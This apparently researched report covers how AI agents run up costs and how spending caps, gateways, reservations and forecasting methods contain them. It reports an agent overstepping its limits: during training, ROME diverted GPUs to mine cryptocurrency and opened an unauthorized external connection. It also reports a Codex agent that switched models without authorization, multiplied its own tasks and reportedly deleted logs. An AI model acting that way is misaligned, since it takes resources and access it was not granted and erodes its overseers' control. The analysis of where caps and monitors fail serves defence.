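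The researchers trained ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. The agent could run code only inside a sandbox, an environment meant to keep it away from other systems. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money.

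The team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals, so the researchers compared the alert times with their training records. The alerts coincided with runs in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. The agent had diverted some of the graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and had opened an unauthorized connection to a computer outside the company. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

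The researchers regard the behavior as a side effect of training an agent to use tools with great freedom. Their logs are good evidence that the agent's own tool calls caused the traffic, but they don't show why it made those calls. Mining wouldn't have helped it complete its tasks. This happened during training, and the team later created examples to teach the model safer behavior. The case shows that an agent can take resources without permission, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in an ordinary company.

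A spending alert might not have caught the cryptocurrency mining, because Alibaba had already provided the processors and the mining didn't have to produce a new invoice. It raised the cost of training by diverting computing power. The first warning came from the firewall, which monitors network traffic rather than spending.

Other cases fall between a fault and a breach of permissions, because the owner gave the agent broad access without saying how much of it to use. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that an agent with access to an Amazon cloud account rented five large machines to scan a hobbyist network. The owner had allowed the agent to rent machines but presumably didn't intend it to rent these. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could reportedly have done the job. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, and Amazon later reduced it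 to $1,894.

*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes a larger incident, in which a single request to a test version of OpenAI's Codex led to 826 additional tasks. The agent reportedly switched to a more expensive model without authorization and expanded a user interface check into work on several other systems. The $78,000 cost is an estimate from a little-known news site, so it is weak evidence. If it is roughly right, each task cost about $94 on average. A reviewer looking at any single task might not have noticed a problem, because the total cost came mostly from the number of tasks.

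### What a low price changes

A stuck agent wastes less money on a cheaper model. Suppose a tool breaks, and an agent works for 100 turns without success before the harness restarts the run. At 10 seconds a turn, that is 3.6 runs an hour. With the example run's token counts, the agent wastes about $16 an hour on Claude Opus 5.5, $8 on Sonnet 5.5 and $2.45 on Haiku 5.5.

But a company with cheaper agents is likely to run more of them and watch each one less closely. Agents that share a tool can all get stuck at once. The table shows the loss for three companies. The numbers of agents and the hours before someone intervenes are invented to show how these factors combine.

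| Model | Waste per agent per hour | Agents affected | Hours before someone intervenes | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | $16 | 10 | 1 | $160 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $8 | 50 | 4 | $1,600 |
| Haiku 5.5 | $2.45 | 200 | 12 | $5,880 |

If the company with 10 Opus agents moved them to Haiku and changed nothing else, its loss would fall from $160 to about $25. The danger is that low prices encourage companies to add agents and leave them unattended for longer.

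Agents at one company are likely to fail together because they often use the same model, harness and tools. A faulty harness update, such as the Claude Code update that disrupted caching in imec's tests, can affect every run that uses it, while a bad instruction from one employee usually affects a few. The repeated reports of compaction loops also suggest that many users can encounter the same fault separately.

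Rare faults become routine at a large scale. If one run in 10,000 gets stuck, a company that runs its agents 1,000 times a month will have a stuck run about once every 10 months. At 100,000 runs a month, it will have about 10 a month, and it can't rely on someone happening to notice each one.

Faults in cheaper agents are also harder to spot. Suppose a company sends an alert whenever an agent spends more than $50 in a day. A stuck Opus agent would trigger it after about three hours, and a stuck Haiku agent after about 20 hours. If 200 Haiku agents got stuck at once, they would waste $490 an hour until then. An alert on their combined spending would catch this much sooner, but it might miss a single stuck agent among 200 healthy ones.

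A lower token price also doesn't reduce the cost of the other services an agent uses. An agent running on a small model can rent a large machine or run an expensive database query as easily as one running on a large model. If nearly all of the accounting agent's $50,000 went to these services, using a model at a tenth of the price would barely have changed the bill.

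## How is a spending limit enforced, and when does it fail?

A spending limit can be a hard cap, which blocks spending after a set amount, or an alert, which only notifies someone. An alert would probably not have stopped the accounting agent in time. A hard cap works without anyone watching, but it can take effect too late or miss some of the spending.

According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, an administrator can set a monthly amount for a whole organization or for one project. This amount is only an alert, and requests continue past it, unless the administrator also turns on a hard limit. With the hard limit on, once spending reaches it, requests fail until someone raises the limit or a new month begins.

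Some OpenAI customers have complained that their caps failed to stop spending. In the forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, a user wrote that OpenAI support had confirmed that project limits only sent notifications. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, another user reported spending $1,800 under a $1,000 cap, although people in the thread disagreed about how long caps had been broken. Nobody has verified these complaints, and OpenAI now documents a working hard limit. A company can test its own cap by setting it to $1 on a test project and running an agent to see whether its requests start to fail.

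### Where a limit can sit

A company can set a spending limit in its account with the model's maker, in a gateway (a server that passes requests between agents and models), in the harness, or in its own code for running agents.

| Place | What it usually counts | When it acts | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's account | Dollars per month | Shortly after recorded spending reaches the limit | Other providers and outside purchases |
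| Gateway | Dollars per person, team or key | Before each request, based on finished requests | Requests that go around the gateway |
| Harness | Turns, tokens or dollars per run | Between turns | Other runs, and sometimes earlier parts of the same job |
| Company's own code | Anything its programmers can measure | Before any action they have made it check | Actions they forgot to include |

A limit on **the provider's account** is the hardest for an agent to get around, because the provider refuses the request on its own servers. It also covers agents the company has forgotten about. However, it can take effect late. OpenAI's limit, for example, takes a little time to spread through its systems, so spending can slightly exceed it. And if one stuck agent uses up an organization's monthly limit on the 5th, every other agent on the account stops too, including any that serve customers.

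**A gateway** can give each employee a separate limit. Anthropic offers one for Claude that checks a developer's spending in a database before every request and adds the cost after every reply. According to Anthropic, administrators can set limits by the day, week or month. A group limit applies to each member separately, so a $500 monthly limit for a group of 2,000 developers allows up to $1 million of spending a month.

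The gateway's totals are estimates. If it can't identify a model, it counts usage at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those rates, a Haiku 5.5 agent with short prompts would use up its limit 50 times too fast, while a Fable 5.2 agent could spend 60% more than its limit.

By default, the gateway also stops enforcing limits if its database doesn't answer within two seconds. A company can choose to block requests instead, but then a database fault stops everyone's work. For unattended agents, blocking is probably the safer choice, since nobody is waiting for an answer and nobody would notice the overspending. Without a database, the open-source gateway LiteLLM also logs one warning at startup and then ignores the global budget, according to its *Budgets, Rate Limits*.

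**The harness** can limit a single run. The simplest way is to cap the number of turns, but this controls spending only loosely, since doubling the example run from 100 turns to 200 nearly triples its cost. In a test by Khan with a spending cap of about half a cent, agents with only a turn limit spent up to 14 times the cap. The turn limits weren't matched to the cap, so the result shows what can happen when a company limits turns instead of spending.

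Claude Code's developer kit enforces a dollar limit using a price table stored on the user's machine. According to Anthropic, spending from before a session resumes doesn't count toward the limit, and clearing the conversation restarts the budget. A job with a $5 limit that resumes nine times could therefore spend $50. Claude Code also can't interrupt a reply to check its cost. In *When the docs fall short*, LinuxJedi gave it a one-cent limit and asked for a 2,000-word essay on bees, and the run cost about 8 cents.

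Anthropic can track costs more accurately when it hosts the agent itself. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar limit that all the agents in a session share and that counts tokens, web searches (a cent each) and running time. Before each model request, the system compares the session's spending with the limit, so each agent can exceed the limit by at most one request.

One request usually costs a few cents but can cost much more at a high effort level. The failed pelican drawing on Sonnet 5.5 cost $1.28, so 20 agents making requests like that could overshoot the limit by about $25. The limit uses list prices, so a company with a 20% discount on everything would reach a $100 limit after paying $80.

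When a company starts many sessions from one template, each gets its own copy of the limit, so a thousand sessions with a $20 limit each can spend $20,000 in total.

**The company's own code** can count things that a provider's limit can't. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software that runs agents and limits tool calls, data read and written, and processor time as well as tokens. A limit of 500 tool calls would have stopped the accounting agent after about $1,700, at its average of $3.33 a call. But each company has to write the checks correctly, and checks that look correct often fail when several agents share a budget.

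### Checking a balance and reserving money

Suppose a team of agents has a $10 cap and has spent $9. Five subagents are each about to make a call that costs $0.80. Each one's code checks the balance, finds $1 left and starts the call. The five calls cost $4, and total spending reaches $13.

Checking more often wouldn't help, because a model's reply can take many seconds and the cost appears in the total only afterward. The solution is to set the money aside before the call:

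1. Estimate the most the call can cost. This is the number of input tokens times their price, plus the maximum number of output tokens times theirs.
2. Compare the estimate with the remaining budget and subtract it if it fits. This has to be one indivisible step, so that no other subagent can read the balance in between.
3. If too little remains, refuse the call.
4. Otherwise, make the call.
5. Find out what the call actually cost and return the unspent part to the budget.

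In the example, the first subagent reserves $0.80 and leaves $0.20, so the other four can't start, and spending stops at $9.80 or less. If the first call costs only $0.15, the code returns $0.65, and the balance of $0.85 is enough for a second subagent to start. It therefore makes sense for refused subagents to wait and try again.

A broken connection can leave it unclear whether the provider processed a call. *Agent libOS* returns the whole reservation only if the call definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the maximum. This can waste some of the budget, but returning the money could let the agents spend it twice.

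The estimate also has to be high enough. According to Hadrian's *Budget Enforcement*, the gateway reserves $0.10 per request by default. With that default, all five subagents in the example could reserve $0.10 each, since the combined $0.50 fits within the remaining $1. They would then spend $4, bringing the total to $13 again.

Gateways that check a limit without reserving part of it for each request can fail in the same way. The anonymous article *Your LLM gateway will silently overspend your budget and bypass your guardrails* cites a user's report about LiteLLM in which five simultaneous requests used 663 tokens under a limit of 100 tokens per minute. The gateway had checked all five against a recorded total of zero. Anthropic's gateway also looks up spending before a request and records it afterward, so a developer running many agents at once could presumably exceed the limit by the cost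 of several requests.

Another method is to divide the budget before the subagents start. *Concordat* (2026), a programming library for agents, subtracts each subagent's allowance from its parent's budget, so two agents can't spend the same money. Early versions had a bug that allowed negative allowances, so a parent with $1 could give a subagent minus $5 and end up with $6. A later version fixed it.

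Dividing a budget can also leave money that no subagent can use. If five subagents split the last $1 evenly, each gets $0.20 and none can afford an $0.80 call.

### What Khan's tests found

Khan tested several ways of sharing a budget on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each trial, three subagents tried to make a call at the same time. A call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the code estimated a maximum of 31. The shared budget was usually 60, enough for two calls but not three.

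| Method | Budget | Trials that overspent | Calls allowed per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check without reserving | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 |
| Reserve from a locked counter (Python) | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 |
| Reserve from a locked counter (Rust) | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 |
| Split the budget in advance (Rust) | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 |
| Split the budget in advance (Rust) | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 |

The lock makes the comparison and subtraction a single step. All three guarded methods kept spending within the budget, but the smaller budget also blocked useful work. Two calls would have cost 46, but the locked counters allowed only one because the estimates for two totaled 62. The split budget gave each subagent 20, less than the estimated cost of a call, so none could start.

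Khan set the model to give nearly identical answers each time, so the 30 trials are little more than one demonstration repeated. They show how the fault works but not how often it happens in practice. Khan's own reservation method never exceeded its cap in another 160 runs, most of them at settings that allow more variation.

Khan built that method as a library of about 1,180 lines in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject programs that use the same value twice. The library applies this rule to budgets, so a program that gives the same budget to two subagents won't compile. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter performed just as well when it used the same cost estimates. The Rust library mainly protects against programmers' mistakes when several agents share a budget, and most companies can get the same protection from a correctly locked counter.

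Khan also compared the library with five existing setups on one agent stuck in a retry loop, with a cap of 2 cents. All five overspent in every one of 30 trials. Three of them limited only the number of turns or steps. The other two, including LiteLLM, tracked dollars but recorded each call's cost only after the call finished, so they let through one call too many. Khan designed both the library and the test, but the explanation is simple enough for a company to check on its own agents.

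### When the estimate is wrong

A reservation has to cover the most expensive possible reply, so it usually ties up more money than the call needs. Khan's default method, which estimates tokens from the length of the text and adds a safety margin, reserved about four to six times the actual cost. At that rate, a company running 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each would reserve as much as $3,000 to spend $500.

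The reservation lasts only until the call finishes, so reserving too much usually does no harm. It matters when the budget is nearly gone or when many agents hold reservations at once. Khan gave an agent 40 small tasks and a 5-cent cap, and the code refused further calls after 22 tasks, with about 4 cents spent. The remaining cent would have paid for about five more tasks at their average cost, but it was too small for the next reservation.

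Asking the provider for an exact token count before each call reduced the reservation to about the actual cost. It added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call, or roughly one and a half to three minutes over a 100-turn run.

Prompt caching makes the problem worse in long runs. On turn 50 of the example run, a cautious reservation has to cover an expired cache and the longest reply allowed. With 120,000 tokens of context and a limit of 8,000 output tokens, that comes to 38 cents on Sonnet 5.5. If the cache is still there and the reply has 500 tokens, the turn costs about 2 cents. A hundred agents at that stage would reserve $38 of a shared budget and spend a little over $2. A company could reserve less by assuming that the cache works, but then a cache fault like the one in imec's tests could push spending over the cap.

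An estimate can also be too low. Khan's guarantee assumes that the maximum output covers everything the provider bills as output. This assumption failed for some reasoning models because their providers billed for hidden reasoning that the maximum didn't cover. Khan reports that this reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible reply. At $10 per million output tokens, a 500-token reply costs half a cent, and 25,000 tokens of hidden reasoning would add 25 cents.

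Whether the output limit covers reasoning depends on the model. It did in Willison's test, where Sonnet 5.5 stopped when its reasoning reached the limit. If the limit doesn't cover reasoning, the company has to set a separate reasoning limit with the provider and include that amount in the reservation.

The last step of the algorithm relies on the provider's token count, which can also be wrong. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the real usage, and two-thirds of 1,000 sessions exceeded their caps. The average overspend across all sessions was 14%. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session overspent, by an average of 138%. Correcting the total against the real bill every three calls reduced that average to 23%. In practice, bills often arrive too late for such frequent corrections, so a daily comparison with the bill is more useful for finding a faulty count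 than for stopping the run it affects.

### Limits on what agents buy or rent

A token limit counts only what the model reads and writes, so it misses charges for machines the agent rents. The agent that scanned a hobbyist network ran up a cloud bill averaging $272 an hour, but the tool calls that rented its five machines may have cost only a few cents in tokens. A token limit can even increase the bill, because rented machines keep running after the agent stops, and the agent may be the only program set up to turn them off. Setting an automatic shutdown time for every rented machine avoids this.

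Many of the spending controls that cloud companies offer depend on slow billing data. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, updates budget figures up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart (AWS, 2026). When spending reaches a threshold, AWS can send an alert or apply a rule that prevents the account from renting more machines, but the rule doesn't turn off machines that are already running.

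A company can use the same budget figures to cut off access to AI models. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* explains how to do this for teams that use Claude Code through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. When spending reaches 100% of the budget, AWS notifies a small program, which adds a rule denying the team access. The block is reliable, but it still starts late because the billing data lags behind usage.

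Other methods act sooner. Automatic alarms based on usage take 5 to 15 minutes to act, according to AWS re:Post's *How to track and limit Amazon Bedrock usage by user*. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes a system that uses detailed billing records with a delay of about an hour. That system costs about $3.50 a month to run, and a nearly immediate version based on request logs costs about $15.50.

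The table shows how much three of the agents described earlier would spend between reaching a limit and being cut off, if they kept spending at their average rate.

| Delay | Compaction loop ($59 a day) | Network scan ($272 an hour) | Accounting agent ($50,000 an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $0.61 | $68 | $12,500 |
| 1 hour | $2.46 | $272 | $50,000 |
| 12 hours | $30 | $3,265 | $600,000 |

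Even AWS's ordinary budget alerts are fast enough to catch a slow loop. No method based on billing data would have caught the accounting agent's fault in time, so that kind of fault calls for a rate limit.

Cloud companies enforce such limits through quotas, for example on requests per minute. The training company KodeKloud points out that a quota takes effect immediately but doesn't cap the monthly total. If the accounting agent had been limited to 60 calls a minute, it would have made at most 3,600 calls in an hour instead of more than 15,000, and the bill would have been about $12,000. An agent running at the full quota all month could still spend a great deal, so the company also needs a total limit.

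Permissions are stricter still, because an agent without permission to rent machines can't run up a bill for them, however it behaves. The company then has to approve each rental or give the agent a fixed set of machines. This works well for routine jobs but less well when the agent's needs are hard to predict.

A company can give an agent a prepaid wallet for purchases from other businesses. Khan describes a service called ATXP that refuses further requests once the wallet is empty. This limits the loss to roughly the amount the company put in, although a request already in progress can exceed it. The limit doesn't control what the agent buys, so an agent with a $200 wallet can spend all of it on the wrong thing.

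### Stopping useful work midway

A cap that works perfectly can still waste money if it stops an agent that was doing well. Suppose the 100-turn example run reaches its cap after turn 80. The company has spent $1.64 and has no result, and starting over will cost another $2.24.

A harness can avoid most of this waste by saving a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's context and files from which the agent can continue later. The cache will probably have expired by then, so caching the context again adds about 43 cents, still much less than the cost of repeating 80 turns. Under Anthropic's session budget, for example, the session pauses with its history and files intact and resumes automatically when someone raises or removes the limit.

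Checkpoints help less with actions outside the agent's own files. If an agent has issued 300 of 500 refunds when it stops, the company needs a reliable record of which customers it has paid, or the resumed agent may pay some of them twice. The safest time to stop is between actions, after each result has been recorded. A paused Anthropic session still accepts results from tool calls that were under way, but it rejects new instructions.

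A company can also make the limit take effect in stages. Claude Code warns developers who use Anthropic's gateway at 75% and 95% of their limit. Warnings like these suit people better than unattended agents, which need an automatic response. LiteLLM's *Budget Fallbacks* describes one such response, which can send requests to a different model once spending on the first reaches its limit. According to *Tokenomics at scale*, the software company Jamf restricts which models its engineers can use as they approach a daily budget, without interrupting active sessions.

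Changing models partway through a run loses the cached context, and the new model may be worse at the task. LiteLLM switches models without telling the user, so an employee could accept a weaker model's work thinking it came from the usual one. A stage that blocks new runs but lets current ones finish avoids both problems, as long as each run also has its own cap.

Setting a spending cap too low can cost more than the faults it prevents. Suppose a company makes 10,000 runs a month that usually cost about $2 each, and one gets stuck and wastes $8 an hour for 12 hours, or $96 in total. A $4 cap on each run would save $92. But if the cap also stops 2% of healthy runs, and each of those wastes $4 in tokens and takes an engineer 10 minutes to restart, the company loses $2,800. If the stopped runs can resume from a checkpoint after a one-minute approval, the loss falls to about $290, which is still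 more than the cap saves.

A $20 cap would stop far fewer healthy runs and still save $76 on the stuck one. But if a shared fault affected 500 runs at once, the $20 caps would allow $10,000 of spending. The company therefore also needs a cap on total spending across all runs, and a rate limit for agents that can use expensive services.

### How many companies can stop a runaway agent?

Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports on a VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises, published in August. The people who answered included software engineers, product managers and data directors. Plumb gives the following answers on how companies control agents' spending:

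| Method | Share |
|---|---|
| Built-in platform controls, such as budget caps or throttling | 30% |
| A custom gateway that intercepts runaway agents | 25% |
| Routing heavy work to cheaper models | 25% |
| Only monitoring after the fact, such as reading logs | 21% |

The "one in five" in the headline is the last group. Plumb's article doesn't include the question companies were asked, so it isn't clear whether they named their only method or their main one. The shares add up to about 100%, which suggests each company gave a single answer. A company that chose routing may also have a hard cap, and one that relies on logs may still have a limit on its provider account.

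Routing can't stop a runaway agent because it only makes each turn cheaper. If the companies that chose routing have no other control, the share that can't stop a runaway agent is 46%, more than twice the headline figure. Throttling doesn't cap total spending either, so some of the 30% with platform controls may also lack a cap.

The sample is so small that, even if it had been random, the true share relying only on monitoring could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. For the same reason, the difference between companies with at least 10,000 employees (18%) and smaller ones (23%) could easily be due to chance.

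A separate survey by the accounting firm KPMG found that only 26% of organizations could see in real time how much it cost to run AI at scale, according to CFO Dive. A company without this information can still have a hard cap, because its provider can enforce one. But the company would have trouble telling whether an agent that hit the cap was stuck or nearly finished.

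## Can an agent tell how much it will spend?

A hard cap can stop a run that was about to succeed, and it lets a hopeless run continue until the money is gone. A company could avoid some of this waste if it knew early what a run was likely to cost. An agent could forecast the cost before it starts, or update the forecast as it works. Even without a forecast, it could spend more carefully if the harness showed it how much of its budget remains. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, with quite different results.

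### Forecasting before the run

Bai and colleagues tested whether coding agents could predict their own token use. For each of the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the agent could inspect the project and run its existing tests, but was told not to fix anything. It then had to estimate how many input and output tokens the repair would use, broken down into stages such as reading, debugging and verification. The instructions included one worked example. Eight models each made three estimates per task, and the researchers compared these with the tokens the same models used when they attempted the repairs.

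The highest correlation between estimated and actual token use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Those estimates accounted for only about 15% of the variation in actual use. Most models predicted input tokens less accurately than output tokens, although input makes up most of the cost of a long run.

All eight models also consistently underestimated their token use, especially for input, and their estimates stayed low even when actual use ran into the millions. One possible reason is that an agent counts the files it expects to read but not how often the harness will resend them. The worked example doesn't explain the bias. Without the example, most models stopped following the instruction to give only an estimate. The two that still followed it, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, underestimated by even more, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. Because the estimates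 are too low, a company that used one as its cap would stop many runs too soon.

Estimates can also be expensive. GPT-5.2's estimate cost less than 6% of what the task cost, and Sonnet 4.5's cost about a third of it. For two older models, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the estimate cost more than twice as much as the task.

Some error in an agent's estimate is unavoidable because the cost of a task varies from run to run. The estimate may still help a company flag tasks that are likely to be expensive and need approval. For repetitive work, the average cost of past runs is probably a better guide, and it costs almost nothing to calculate.

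### Updating the forecast during a run

A run provides evidence that wasn't available at the start, such as a repair that keeps failing its tests. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether models use such evidence to improve their estimates:

1. An agent attempts a task, and the researchers record every turn, its cost and the final result.
2. They show the same model the record up to the end of the first turn, with a summary of the tokens used so far.
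3. The model gives a range for the remaining cost or declares that it can't finish the task within the budget.
4. The researchers repeat this for every later turn except the last, and compare the answers with what happened in the recorded run.

For example, if the agent used 600 more tokens after turn 4, a range of 500 to 700 is correct and a range of 300 to 500 is too low.

| Environment | Task | Limit |
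|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Pushing boxes to targets in a grid puzzle | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answering questions that need several searches | 3,500 tokens |
| SWE-bench | Repairing faults in real software | 160 turns |
| Warehouse | Managing a simulated company's stock and cash for about five months | Money, time and storage space |

The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, all with reasoning turned off or set low. The SWE-bench and Warehouse results are more relevant to companies than those for Sokoban and Search-R1, whose limits are smaller than the 20,000 tokens of fixed context in the 100-turn example run.

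Models that completed more tasks were not reliably better at estimating costs. The correlation was about 0.35. It was based on at most 20 combinations of model and environment, so the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 0.7. The two skills may well be related, but a company can't judge a model's estimates by its success rate.

The estimates were also too optimistic. In every combination, the incorrect ranges were more often too low than too high. The best combination, Gemini on Warehouse, produced correct ranges only half the time. Models were also slow to detect failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most of the change in these ratings came in the last fifth of the run.

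### Stopping early

Lin and colleagues then used the recorded runs to estimate the effect of stopping a run the first time the model declared its task impossible. This would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have stopped some runs that went on to succeed, lowering success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

These savings look large for models that recognize failure so late. One reason is that declaring the task impossible once is enough to stop a run, even if the model calls it feasible on most other turns. Another is that Warehouse raised the average, because the researchers set its targets so that half of the runs would fail, and early stopping saved 42% to 91% of the tokens in those runs. Warehouse also accounted for 97% of the times a model wrongly declared a task impossible.

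On SWE-bench, early stopping saved between 7% and 51% and never cut off a successful run. This is encouraging for coding work, although each model had only 18 to 40 failed runs. On Search-R1, early stopping saved almost nothing for four of the five models, because most runs ended within a few turns.

The effect on a company's bill would be smaller. Suppose 30% of runs fail, failed runs cost as much as successful ones, and stopping failed runs early saves half their cost. The total bill then falls by 15%, or an average of 34 cents per run for the 100-turn example on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

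Lin and colleagues' savings don't include what the company would pay for the estimates. If the company asked for an estimate after every turn, the model would reread the whole context 100 times, which would cost about $1.20. If each answer took 300 tokens, the answers would add another 30 cents, so the company would spend about $1.50 to save 34 cents. Asking every ten turns would cost about 16 cents, so it could save money.

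Asking less often also reduces false alarms, in which a task is wrongly judged impossible. Suppose 1% of the estimates in healthy runs are false alarms, and these errors are independent. Asking 10 times would stop about 10% of healthy runs, and asking 100 times would stop 63%. In practice, errors probably cluster in a few difficult runs, so fewer would be stopped.

### Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7

The cheaper of the two Claude models sometimes gave the better estimates.

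| Environment | Correct ranges, Sonnet 4.6 | Correct ranges, Opus 4.7 | Tokens saved in failed runs, Sonnet 4.6 | Tokens saved in failed runs, Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 36.5% | 23.1% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Sokoban | 45.1% | 46.4% | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench | 22.3% | 30.3% | 45.2% | 29.1% |
| Warehouse | 17.3% | 35.9% | 74.3% | 41.9% |

Sonnet's ranges were more accurate than Opus's on Search-R1, although Opus answered more of the questions correctly (75.8% compared with 71.1%). Chance may explain part of the difference in range accuracy, because each model made only about 100 estimates. Opus gave better ranges on SWE-bench and Warehouse.

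Early stopping would have saved more with Sonnet than with Opus in three of the four environments. Across all four, it would have saved 50% of the tokens in Sonnet's failed runs and 28% in Opus's. Sonnet also raised slightly more false alarms, in 3.3% of its estimates on successful runs against 2.2% for Opus. Each model judged only its own runs, so the savings also depend on how it fails. Stopping early saves more tokens when a model spends many turns going in circles than when it fails quickly.

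Much smaller models can learn part of this skill. Lin and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on a simpler version of Sokoban, and its accuracy in judging whether a task was still possible rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. Its ranges improved less, reaching 47% correct after a second stage of training. When the researchers trained estimators on one kind of task and tested them on another, the estimators kept only 17% to 36% of their score. A company would therefore need to train an estimator on its own type of work.

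### Forecasting with a separate program

A separate program can make the forecast instead of the agent. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) used 11,712 recorded runs to train and test a statistical program based on decision trees. The program updates its forecast after each call to the agent's model, using inputs such as the length of the last request, the number of items left in the agent's plan and the number of calls without progress. It doesn't use a language model, and all its forecasts for a coding run take about 33 milliseconds in total.

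TokenCast splits a run into stages. For each stage, it predicts how much the context will grow and how many later calls will reread it, then adds the stage's other costs. It also forecasts the total directly and combines the two estimates.

In one recorded run, the model Qwen3.8-27B had to answer a question about a long text. It found its answer on the first call but couldn't save it because a file with that name already existed. Dealing with the file took five more calls, each of which reread about 130,000 tokens. The run used 787,000 tokens, 83% of them after the model had found its answer. When the first attempt to save failed, TokenCast's forecast rose from 526,000 to 835,000 tokens.

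Before a run starts, TokenCast predicts token use hardly better than the agent does. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, its average error was 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the agent. Both errors are large, given that half of the GPT-5.4 runs in a related test used fewer than 234,000 tokens. During a run, TokenCast's average error in predicting the remaining use was 80,000 tokens, compared with 126,000 for the agent.

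TokenCast also gives ranges that should contain the true total 90% of the time. The ranges it gave before a run started contained the total 82% of the time, but were 752,000 tokens wide on average. The agents' own ranges were less than half as wide and contained the total only 53% of the time. So an agent's range may look precise enough to plan with but be too narrow.

The program also needs records of similar work. When it predicted remaining use on unfamiliar types of task, its errors were 47% larger than those in the agents' own estimates. After it had learned from 20 tasks of the new type, its errors were 15% smaller than the agents'.

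### TokenCast's stopping rule

To control a budget, TokenCast applies this rule after each call:

stop if tokens used so far + chosen quantile of predicted remaining tokens > budget

A quantile is a value that the outcome has a given chance of falling below. If the 5% quantile is 60,000 tokens, the program estimates a 5% chance that the run will use fewer than 60,000 more tokens before it finishes.

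Suppose a run has a budget of 277,000 tokens and has used 150,000. The 5% quantile of its remaining use is 60,000 and the median is 140,000. With the 5% quantile, the expected total is 210,000, so the run continues. With the median, the total is 290,000, so it stops. A higher quantile saves more money on runs that won't finish, but it also stops more runs that might have.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the rule by replaying 288 recorded runs of GPT-5.4 on 144 SWE-bench tasks at seven budgets. They used other runs to choose the quantile (5%, 50% or 95%) that used the fewest tokens while letting at least as many runs finish as a fixed cap would. The table shows three of the seven budgets.

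| Budget (tokens) | Runs that finished | Average use, fixed cap | Average use, TokenCast | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 174,000 | 30% | 154,700 | 101,100 | 34.6% |
| 277,000 | 60% | 210,400 | 165,000 | 21.6% |
| 604,000 | 90% | 280,700 | 258,800 | 7.8% |

At every budget, TokenCast let the same share of runs finish as the fixed cap did. A run counted as finished if the agent reached the end of its recorded run, whether or not its repair worked. TokenCast saved tokens by stopping runs before they reached the cap, so it saved the most when the cap was tight enough to stop most runs, and few companies would choose a cap that tight. With the largest budget, it saved about 22,000 tokens per run, or roughly 4 cents at Sonnet 5.5's uncached input price.

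The same rule cost more than a fixed cap when it relied on the agent's own estimates. On average across the seven budgets, a run used about 300,000 tokens, including 166,000 for the estimates, compared with 215,000 under the cap. Fewer runs also finished (44% compared with 60%).

### What a replay leaves out

Lin et al. and Ouyang et al. both tested early stopping on recorded runs and left live use to future work. The estimate can't affect the agent's work in a replay, but in a live run the question and answer might stay in the context and distract the agent, or the agent might give up on a difficult task it could have solved. A separate program such as TokenCast avoids the distraction, but it can still stop a run that would have succeeded.

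The recorded runs also contain mostly ordinary failures. The GPT-5.4 coding runs in the TokenCast study averaged roughly 20 calls, while the accounting agent made more than 15,000 in under an hour. A program trained on short benchmark runs may not produce a useful forecast for a fault like that. The two studies measured only tokens, except for Warehouse's simulated purchases, so they can't show whether a forecast would catch an agent that rents expensive machines.

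### Showing the agent what remains

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested live agents with a method called Budget Tracker. After each tool result, the harness adds a note stating how many tool calls the agent has used and how many remain. The opening instructions explain how to adjust. For example, a web research agent should try three to five different searches at once when at least 70% of the budget is left, and should make one focused search and open at most one page when less than 30% is left. The harness still ends the run when no calls remain.

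Without these notes, agents largely ignored the size of their budget. A research agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question whether its limit was 30 or 100. With the notes and a limit of 100 calls per tool, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points across three models and three sets of research questions. Some of these gains were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

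The gains were larger with tight limits, and on customer service and coding tasks.

| Task and model | Limit on tool calls | Success without tracker | Success with tracker | Cost without tracker | Cost with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% | 5.2¢ | 6.8¢ |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% | 2.6¢ | 2.7¢ |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% | 2.9¢ | 3.0¢ |
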